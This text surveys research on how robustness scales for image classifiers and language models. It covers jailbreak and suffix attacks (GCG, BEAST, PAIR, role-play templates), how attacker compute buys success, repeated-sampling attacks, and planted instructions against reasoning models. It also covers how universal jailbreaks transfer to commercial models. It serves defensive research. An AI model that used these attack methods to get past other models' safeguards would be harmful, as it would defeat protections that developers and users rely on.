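However, the leaderboard is incomplete. Its 98 robust models for this task all date from 2018 to 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97%, which the leaderboard does not include. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the paper reports 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for the best leaderboard entry in its comparison.

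The new CIFAR-10 figure lies a little above the predicted curve. A WideResNet would need about three times the compute of the 2024 record run to gain those 1.3 points, according to the formula. Wu and colleagues' run seems to have used only about one and a half times the compute of the record run, so changing the architecture probably shifted the curve slightly. Their smaller experiments are consistent with the formula on which factors matter. A larger transformer gained 0.9 points over a smaller one, while training the smaller one three times as long gained 1.2. Under PGD, a transformer trained only on real images had 56.9% accuracy, and one trained mostly on synthetic images had 73.8%.

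AutoAttack scores can be too high when a defence has unusual parts. One RobustBench entry adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which raised its AutoAttack score to 75.28%. An attack adapted to that operation lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. Wu and colleagues' transformer has no such addition, so its score is easier to believe.

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether large synthetic training sets contain images so similar to the test images that they inflate robustness scores. If they do, part of the benefit from data in the scaling laws would come from training on images close to those in this particular test.

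*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that increasing both the amount of synthetic data and the size of the model raised ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack to 71.54%, half a percentage point above the web-scale network. The CIFAR-10 formula does not cover ImageNet, which has larger images, more classes and a smaller usual perturbation budget, so these records are not evidence for or against the 90% ceiling.

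### How far the extrapolation goes

Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted runs span about three orders of magnitude in compute, and the estimated compute needed to reach human accuracy is more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. Small differences between formulas matter over that distance. For one of their better datasets, the three formulas predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 at 10²⁵ operations. The straight line relating loss to accuracy converts these to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The relationship can't stay linear down to zero loss, where the line gives an accuracy of 126%.

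The fit also excluded small networks trained on large, good datasets, because they did worse than the formula predicted. Including them hardly changed the main formula's constants, so this exclusion matters less than the extrapolation. A more basic limitation is that every run used WideResNets and almost the same training method. The laws estimate what scaling up this method would achieve, and a better method could have a different curve. Bartoldson and colleagues argue for better algorithms and architectures instead of scale alone.

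The 90% ceiling also applies only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8. The large network that did well under such changes in Chen and colleagues' tests failed almost completely under warps. Scaling laws fitted to warps or to a larger pixel budget could look entirely different.

### Universal and transferred attacks within the same budget

These scaling studies all measure robust accuracy with attacks tailored to each image. The results also bound universal attacks, because a universal perturbation cannot cause more errors than the worst tailored perturbations within the same budget. If AutoAttack found every image on which the 2024 record network can fail, no universal perturbation with a budget of 8 could bring its accuracy below 73.71%. At the predicted ceiling, a universal perturbation could cause errors on at most about a tenth of images. Both limits are provisional because AutoAttack can miss successful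 perturbations.

The limit is probably very loose. Known universal attacks at this budget were already almost ineffective against Shafahi and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which was far less robust to tailored attacks than today's networks. The slow rise of the per-image curve therefore doesn't mean that universal robustness is rising equally slowly, and there may be little left for scale to improve.

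The human ceiling probably also matters less for universal attacks, because one fixed pattern within a budget of 8 is unlikely to change what many different photographs show. Errors under a universal attack are therefore more likely to be real mistakes by the network.

The limit covers fewer attacks on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' 71.0% is for a budget of 4, while universal perturbations on ImageNet usually have a budget of 10. Xie and Yuille used a budget of 16, which is large enough, but their attacks aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class. Causing any error is easier, so their figures don't limit attacks with that goal. Measuring universal attacks at a budget of 10 on Wang and colleagues' series of networks would show directly whether scale helps.

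The same limit applies to transferred attacks within the budget, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. But scaling up adversarial training may give attackers better surrogates. GPT-4 correctly labelled only 44% of the images that had fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting network, although it did not label the unaltered versions, so some of its errors may be unrelated to the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that networks closer to human robustness are also more useful for making pictures that mislead people, which agrees with Gaziv and colleagues' experiments on human viewers.

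## Scaling studies of language models under attack

The image classifiers behind these scaling laws were all trained on attacked images, so the laws don't show how size affects robustness without adversarial training. Howe and colleagues tested language models both with and without it. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ in little except size.

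Most of the tests used classification. Howe and colleagues gave each model an output layer that chooses between two labels, then trained it on 20,000 examples of one task. The six tasks were to spot spam emails, tell positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB), pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and identify the longer of two words. Small models can do most of these well. On spam, the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate and the largest 99%, so their behavior under attack can be compared fairly. A seventh task, StrongREJECT, gave models harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse, and GPT-4o judged whether they had answered.

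They ran three suffix attacks:

- RandomToken adds ten random tokens and keeps drawing new sets until one works or the budget runs out.
- GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, also adds ten tokens but needs the model's weights. In each round it uses the gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tests 128 of them and keeps the best.
- BEAST builds a suffix of 25 tokens one token at a time without using gradients, and keeps the seven best candidates at every step.

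*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a blog post about an earlier version of the study, explains that short added strings rarely change what a text means, so a spam email with a few odd tokens at the end is still spam. A real spammer could also rephrase the email or swap in synonyms, which these tests leave out. The searches also fitted a separate suffix to each input, so the success rates are for tailored attacks. A universal suffix of the same length could not succeed more often than the best tailored suffixes, though a search may not find the best ones.

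### Size without adversarial training

Larger Pythia models were often, but not always, harder to attack. On IMDB, ten rounds of GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference.

Size mattered even less in Qwen2.5. It helped somewhat on IMDB and the harmlessness task, did not help on spam, and had no clear effect on the helpfulness task. The narrower range of sizes explains part of this. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data also played a role, since it was a huge collection of text, much of it written by larger models.

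StrongREJECT was the only test in which every increase in model size lowered the attack success rate. It used the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think the larger models had learned more from that training.

The attacker's computing had a much steadier effect than the model's size. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly followed a straight line:

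$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 50% to 67%. In most of the tests, a was smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped the attacker less. Exceptions included BEAST on the spam task, where larger models of both families did worse.

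Larger models always took more compute to attack, partly because every round of an attack runs the model. Attacks also needed more rounds to succeed against larger Pythia models, whereas they needed about the same number against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

### Adversarial training in rounds

Howe and colleagues then hardened the classifiers with repeated rounds of adversarial training. They trained every size of Pythia this way, but Qwen2.5 only up to 7 billion parameters. In each round the trainer does the following:

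1. Attack 200 training examples using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the unaltered training data. The share of attacked examples grows from 200 in the first round to 800 from the fourth round on.
3. Train the model on these examples with their correct labels.

Sampling favours attacked examples that are recent or still cause a high loss. This resembles training on a growing stock of universal perturbations, which worked poorly on images, but here the trainer keeps adding fresh attacks against the current model and gradually stops using old ones. The attack also gets stronger during training, from 8 to 64 rounds of GCG search, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops succeeding.

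On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. Further training brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. The protection also held against GCG with 128 rounds of search, twice the maximum used in training. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate. A suffix leaves the original text intact, which may be why the models didn't lose useful features.

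Adversarial training that used only 0.001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute reduced the success rate of a spam attack from about 50% to less than 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute in both cases.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more compute overall, because each example takes more compute in a larger model. A large model that started out more robust than a small one stayed ahead by a similar proportion as training continued.

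### When the attack changes

At every size, models trained on GCG attacks also resisted BEAST, and their resistance to BEAST grew in step with their resistance to GCG. Training on random tokens helped much less. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and cut it by even less against large ones.

In a more revealing test, Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on attacks that add a string to the end of the prompt, then moved the string to 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their protection. Small models improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving. When the string came at the front of the prompt, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. The front-of-prompt test took a lot of compute and used only one random seed, so its details may be unreliable, but image classifiers trained on pixel attacks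 fail similarly when images are slightly warped.

The model size needed to resist a moved string seems to depend on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model resisted moved strings on spam detection but not on the harder task of judging which conversation is more harmless. Greater size therefore appears to extend the protection slightly beyond the training set. Putting strings at the front of some training examples would easily fix this particular gap, but only if the defender anticipated it.

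### The offence-defence balance

In Howe and colleagues' plot of the attacker's compute for a 2% success rate against the defender's compute, both axes are logarithmic. The results for each model size lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A=c\,D^{\,s}.$$

Here D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's compute per input, c is a constant and s is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, an attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. Every measured slope was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would only have to double their compute when the defender quadrupled theirs. The defender did even worse against strings inserted in the middle of the text.

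Howe and colleagues still think defence could win in the long run, because the lines for larger models lie higher, meaning that an attacker needs more compute against a larger model for the same defence compute. A defender who enlarges the model and also trains it for longer moves from one line up to the next. If the lines rise fast enough, the attacker's compute can grow faster than the defender's, even though each line has a slope below 1.

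Part of this rise may reflect the compute needed to run a larger model. For example, with the invented slope of 0.5, a model four times larger might need the same number of training rounds and fail after the same number of attack rounds. The defender and the attacker would then each use four times as much compute. On the smaller model, quadrupling the defender's compute would only have doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the larger model's line is twice as high even though the model is no more robust. The larger Pythia models did withstand more rounds, so some of the rise is real. But an attacker who builds the suffix on a small surrogate model, or copies one from a website, avoids the extra compute.

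The extrapolation assumes that the lines keep rising for models far larger than 11.6 billion parameters, and that attackers keep running GCG against the target itself and placing the adversarial string where the defender expects it. The count of defence compute also leaves out pretraining, which a developer would do anyway but which takes nearly all the compute used to train a larger model. However, Howe and colleagues note that GCG is a slow way to produce training attacks, and that methods that perturb the model's internal numbers instead might reduce the compute needed for defence.

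### What an attacker's computing buys

GCG needs much more compute than the most efficient attacks on chatbots. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) measured how the success of jailbreaks grows with the attacker's compute. They compared optimisation, prompts that a language model rewrites after each failure, selection from many samples, and genetic algorithms. Attacks that rewrite prompts generally needed the least compute and were also hard to detect. When attacks started from the same prompt, rewriting made more progress than optimisation.

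They fitted the results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. If the ceiling is 80% and the curve gets halfway there with ten units of compute, it gives 40% after ten units, 60% after twenty and 70% after thirty. In Howe and colleagues' formula, the success rate always approaches 100% as compute increases. The two curves can look alike over the range of a typical experiment, but only the first allows for requests that keep failing however much compute is used, so neither reliably predicts results far beyond the data.

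*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on how model size changes the compute an attack needs. It tests three sizes of Qwen2.5 against three attacks: GCG; PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt; and JailBroken, which wraps the request in one of eight templates, such as a role-play scene. The table shows the compute per request needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of arithmetic operations, and the success rate with ten steps of each attack.

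| Model size | GCG cost | GCG success | PAIR cost | PAIR success | Template cost | Template success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute needed for GCG rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compute needed for templates rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against compute-intensive gradient attacks and hardly at all against attacks that need little compute. However, most of the 20-fold rise comes from running a bigger model, because the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest and the compute per GCG step grows roughly in proportion. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of real resistance, although ten steps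 is a very short run for GCG.

The second half is harder to dispute, because templates still succeeded against the largest model 94% of the time. Their cost grew more slowly than model size because part of it is a fixed amount for a separate model that judges each answer. An attacker who reads the answers would avoid that fixed cost.

Counting operations also fails to account for the reuse of existing jailbreaks, which matters for universal attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that an attack that looks up ready-made jailbreaks in a table counts as using no compute, since somebody else did the search. The paper argues that such prompts are of limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against them. Until a developer does, though, an offence-defence plot of compute per input can't capture how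 easily people can reuse a universal jailbreak.

### Repeated attempts

A chatbot's answers vary at random, so an attacker can also send the same prompt many times. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied how fast the chance of at least one harmful answer grows with the number of attempts, k. Let P be the probability that a model answers a given prompt safely. P is different for different prompts, and the chance that all k attempts fail, averaged over prompts, is the average of P to the power k. For large k, and under a mild assumption about the safest prompts, Halder and colleagues prove that

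$$1-\Pi_k\ \sim\ C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}.$$

Π_k is the attack success rate after k attempts, and C is a constant. The highest safety probability that any prompt approaches is e^(−μ). The exponent ν is larger when prompts near that limit are rarer.

If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the failure rate falls slowly. For example, if P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of P^k is 1/(k+1), so all 50 attempts fail on about 2% of prompts. If an attack lowers the top of the range to 0.9, that average is multiplied by 0.9^50, and all 50 attempts fail on about 0.01% of prompts.

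In Halder and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's failures fell slowly without an added attack string. With one, they fell exponentially in weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but still slowly in the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5. Halder and colleagues attribute this difference to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from that of size.

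*Escaping Alignment* (2026) offers a different explanation for the exponential decline in an attack's failure rate. An experiment uses a limited set of requests, and enough attempts will break all but the hardest one. The failure rate then depends on that request alone, and for any single request it falls exponentially. In a test with up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, the decline became exponential at around 1,000, which the paper attributes to the size of the test set and not to the model. The slower decline before that point didn't follow a fixed power law, because the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred.

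The objection may not explain everything Halder and colleagues found, since the attack string changed the curve while the set of requests stayed the same. But the string makes every request easier, so the hardest one would also dominate the curve sooner. The exponential phase is an artefact if it starts later as researchers add more requests. Either way, a curve fitted to a few hundred requests is weak evidence about how often a model will fail on rare, well-defended ones.

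### More reasoning before the answer

More compute also helps the defender after training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, with different amounts of reasoning. Neither model had been adversarially trained on the tasks.

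In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, or give the right answer plus 1 or times 7. One attack filled the passage with many worked examples that gave the wrong kind of answer. Longer passages worked better, but for any given length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests the success rate rose at first, apparently because the model needed a little reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

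Some of the attacks were universal. In one, the attacker gave the model numerical vectors in place of tokens, using gradients to fit them to a set of training problems. The same vectors also worked on new problems. An ordinary user could not carry out this attack. Vectors of unlimited size succeeded nearly every time. When Zaremba and colleagues limited the vectors to normal size, more reasoning made the attack less successful, but it remained quite effective with enough vectors.

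Reasoning also helped against instructions hidden in web pages, where the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. For harmful requests, more reasoning improved resistance to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, but made little difference against a language model that devised its own attacks and learned from its failures. This attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

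Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity, because their attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request, for example by turning a question about hiding one's plans into one about online privacy. The automatic grader counted a useful answer as a success for the attacker, although answering might not have broken the model's rules. This objection to the measurement is reasonable, but it also means the results don't show how well reasoning protects against adaptive attacks on clearly harmful requests.

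Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five levels of reasoning it was using. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
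| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

More reasoning roughly doubled the work of finding a new attack and halved the success rate of reused ones, though that rate stopped falling after the third reasoning level. The differences between the middle levels mean little because the test used so few prompts.

Attackers can also exploit the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made other attacks more effective, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, but confusing inputs might cause both the long reasoning and the errors.

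Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in 12 open models. They cut the reasoning off at a set length or, if the model stopped early, added the word "Wait" to keep it going. When they raised the limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions planted in its data, up from 35%. It did not reveal the secrets in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, as with the OpenAI models.

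These gains depend on hiding the reasoning. If each token has some small chance p of revealing a secret or repeating a planted instruction, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Wu and colleagues found that, as one 14-billion-parameter model reasoned for longer, the share of its reasoning texts free of planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. A password leaked in the reasoning is a real failure. A planted instruction that appears there may be harmless if the final answer ignores it, unless the model can use tools while it reasons and acts on the instruction then.

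The benefit of extra reasoning may also depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Adversarial training makes the training data more like attacked inputs, so robust models should gain most. The paper reports this pattern across several models and attacks, and finds that less robust models begin to benefit when the attack budget is smaller. If the proposal is right, extra reasoning can supplement adversarial training but can't replace it.

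### Size, safety training and capability

The effect of safety training is easiest to see by comparing models of the same size. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 after each stage of its training. The model learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning, then from pairs of better and worse answers in preference training. The last stage rewards it for answers that a program can check. The table gives success rates after ten steps.

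| Stage completed | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The later training stages undid much of the protection. The success rate of template attacks rose by 40 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, whereas making Qwen2.5 about 15 times larger lowered it by only five points. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that the final rewards did nothing to reinforce refusal.

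Safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75% on a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. Protection also varied by subject. Reaching 50% success with templates against this model took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. Wang and colleagues likewise found that success depends heavily on the request, with misinformation usually the easiest harm to obtain.

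These results help explain why studies of size disagree. Size had no consistent effect on robustness in Howe and colleagues' undefended classifiers, but it helped in models that had learned to refuse or had been adversarially trained. Size seems to matter mainly because larger models learn more from each example and apply it a little more broadly, but what they learn still depends on the training. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues that found that robustness to jailbreaks fell as pretraining compute rose, which would be odd if size itself protected models.

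The attacker's abilities matter too. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek, 2025) reports over 6,000 conversations in which language models of 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters tried to jailbreak one another. Answers were more harmful when the attacker was large relative to the target. Average harm had a correlation of 0.51 with the logarithm of the size ratio, so that ratio accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Harm was much more strongly correlated with how often the attacking model refused to take part (−0.93). A model's safety training can evidently hide how dangerous it would be as an attacker if it didn't refuse.

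Other researchers have measured capability by scores on general tests instead of model size. Their scaling law predicts the success of attacks on a given target from the capability gap between attacker and target. Attackers with higher scores on social-science questions also tended to succeed more often, which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. The researchers expect human attackers to become less effective as models become more capable than humans.

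The PAIR results are a reason for caution about that forecast. An attacking model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 99% of the time against a target with 0.5 billion and 97% of the time against a target of its own size, though attacking the larger target took more than twice as much compute. A universal jailbreak would weaken the forecast further, because one capable attacker can find a prompt that far less capable people then reuse.

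The controlled experiments on size stop at 14 billion parameters, well short of the largest commercial models. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested multi-turn attacks on ten frontier models from eight companies, and the attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against six of them. Those six models were large and had safety training, so the two together are not enough to prevent such attacks.

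## Jailbreaks that carry over between language models

A jailbreak built on one language model sometimes works on others, including commercial models whose weights the attacker has never seen. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first striking evidence of this and introduced GCG, the suffix search that Howe and colleagues later used in their scaling study.

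"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" searched for a single suffix that would make a model comply with 25 harmful requests when added to the end of each, then tried it on 100 new ones. A suffix built on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, made that model comply with 98% of the new requests, and one built on Llama-2-7B-Chat made that model comply with 84%. The paper then built suffixes on several open models together, from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, and tested them on five commercial models with 388 requests.

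| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as broken if any of the four suffixes worked, so it overstates how universal each suffix is. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also drew eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Even so, a model has a serious weakness if a single string that was never fitted to it breaks a third of requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes did well against OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

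### Why a later study found little transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) titled their reply *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, using "trigger" to mean a suffix. In the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they make the narrower claim that suffixes don't transfer consistently.

Suffixes built on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models were tested on 13 open models. They had almost no effect on the six that had gone through preference training for safety, which came from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Among the other seven, the suffixes transferred to some extent to MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. Two other search methods gave similarly inconsistent results.

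The two studies also counted success differently. According to Meade and colleagues, Zou and colleagues checked answers for particular strings of text. This kind of test can count any answer without a stock refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Meade and colleagues instead used Llama-Guard, a language model that labels answers as harmful or harmless but doesn't check whether a harmful answer is relevant to the request. They also subtracted the success rate without a suffix from the rate with one, and averaged over three suffixes. If a model answers 30% of harmful requests without a suffix and 45% with one, the suffix scores 45% by Zou and colleagues' method and 15 percentage points by Meade and colleagues' method.

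To see how much these differences mattered, Meade and colleagues repeated part of the earlier study using its original settings. They got similar results on four open models and found no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which Zou and colleagues had not reported transfer results. They conclude that the two studies disagree because they tested different models. This is probably right, but the evidence is limited because three of the four open models had been used to build the suffixes, so of the four only MPT-7B-Chat tested transfer. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, and they warn that OpenAI may have patched its models since the earlier study.

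The length of the search could also matter. Zou and colleagues searched for 500 steps and found that transfer improved at first and then declined, apparently because the suffix began to overfit the surrogate models. Meade and colleagues' searches averaged about 1,730 steps. But when they repeated the earlier study with 500 steps, the attack still had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

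### What preference training contributes

The preference-trained models also resisted direct attacks. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only four points on average. Because the suffixes barely worked on the model they were built on, their failure to transfer is weak evidence of how much models have in common.

Models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone were much weaker. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the resulting model refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the chat model. But after 100 steps of GCG, suffixes had raised its rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points, while the chat model's rate had not changed.

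A controlled comparison doesn't show that preference training itself makes models more robust to jailbreaks. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one with preference training and one with example answers, and found them about equally easy to jailbreak. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data insufficient. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that preference training made Tulu 3 easier to attack with GCG. Human attackers had also tested several of the robust models extensively, so the content of the training data may matter more than the training method.

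### Measuring strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to predict which jailbreaks transfer and between which models. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. GPT-4o-mini scored each of the two million answers from 0 (a refusal or an irrelevant reply) to 1 (a fully harmful and useful reply).

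If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores of a model's ten answers to a prompt, the prompt's strength and success on that model are

$$\text{strength}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}s_j,\qquad \text{success}=\max_j s_j.$$

A prompt that produces nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly a fifth of prompts, the ten answers ranged from 0 to 1, so a study that samples only one answer per prompt, as Meade and colleagues' did, can miss many successful attacks.

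To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal state at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction they found the 100 others with the nearest internal states. This gives every model a set G of neighbouring pairs, and the similarity of models A and B is

$$m(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}.$$

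If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every instruction, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Rotating a model's internal coordinates doesn't affect the result, because it leaves the distances unchanged.

Researchers measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on one model, the source, predicts its success on another, the target. Their statistic is the chance that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed on the target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. No pair of highly similar models had a low score, although some dissimilar pairs had high ones. The score rose with similarity much more consistently among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

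The finding for large models rests on little data. Angell and colleagues count 380 pairs of models, but each pair appears twice with the same values, so there are 190 distinct pairs. Only six models have 14 billion parameters or more, which leaves 15 pairs, and three of the six are successive versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer for measuring similarity because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the link between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it is.

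A high score is also possible when few jailbreaks transfer. If only 5% of prompts break the target, but they are the 5% that were strongest on the source, prediction is perfect. This may be why the result looks so different from that of Meade and colleagues, who failed to transfer suffixes between two sizes of Llama 2. The prompts also differ, since most of the 33 strategies use role-play, persuasion, formatting rules or simple codes instead of suffixes found by search.

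### Making one model resemble another

Similar models often have similar training data, which could cause both the similarity and the transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly, through distillation. They trained one model, the student, to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests, and kept the student's own refusals of harmful ones. The student never saw how the other model answered a harmful request.

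In each of three pairs of models from different families, one model, the student, was trained to imitate the other. Similarity rose in all three pairs, for example from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new attacks built on the student.

The experiment is much better evidence of a cause than the comparison of existing models, and it supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT. But imitation changes a model's style and knowledge along with its internal states, and any of these changes might help a jailbreak transfer. Similarity also rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer. Training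 a student on a third model's answers would help show whether transfer depends on resemblance to the particular target.

Angell and colleagues conclude that stronger safeguards inside a model can't stop this kind of attack, and they recommend separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. The recommendation seems sound, but the conclusion goes beyond their evidence because they tested ordinary chat models, not ones hardened by adversarial training.

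### Whether larger models share more weaknesses

Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that models are converging on one way of representing the world. If so, a jailbreak found on one large model would be more likely to work on others. Angell and colleagues think their results fit this idea, but they found only that similarity predicts transfer better among large models, which doesn't mean that large models are more alike. Comparing similarity scores between model families at several sizes would test convergence more directly.

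Even models that group texts in the same way may not share every weakness. Gupta and colleagues built universal jailbreaks for eight language models out of numerical vectors instead of tokens. These jailbreaks mostly failed on other models with internal states of the same size, and worked only where the models' internal coordinates were closely aligned. Gupta and colleagues also use this need for alignment to explain why image jailbreaks transfer less than text ones.

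Size does little by itself to protect models from direct attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduces a set of 510 harmful requests and a standard procedure for testing models on them. The paper compares 18 attacks and 33 language models. It finds no correlation between size and attack success within six model families, at sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Attack success differed greatly between families, which the paper attributes to training data and methods. Every attack had a low success rate against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

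### Training on suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues also hardened a chat model by training it on GCG attacks. One attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes, so making new ones from scratch for every batch was impractical. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. At each training step it slightly improves eight of them against the current model, much as Shafahi and colleagues carried one universal perturbation through all of training. It then trains the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, and adds ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

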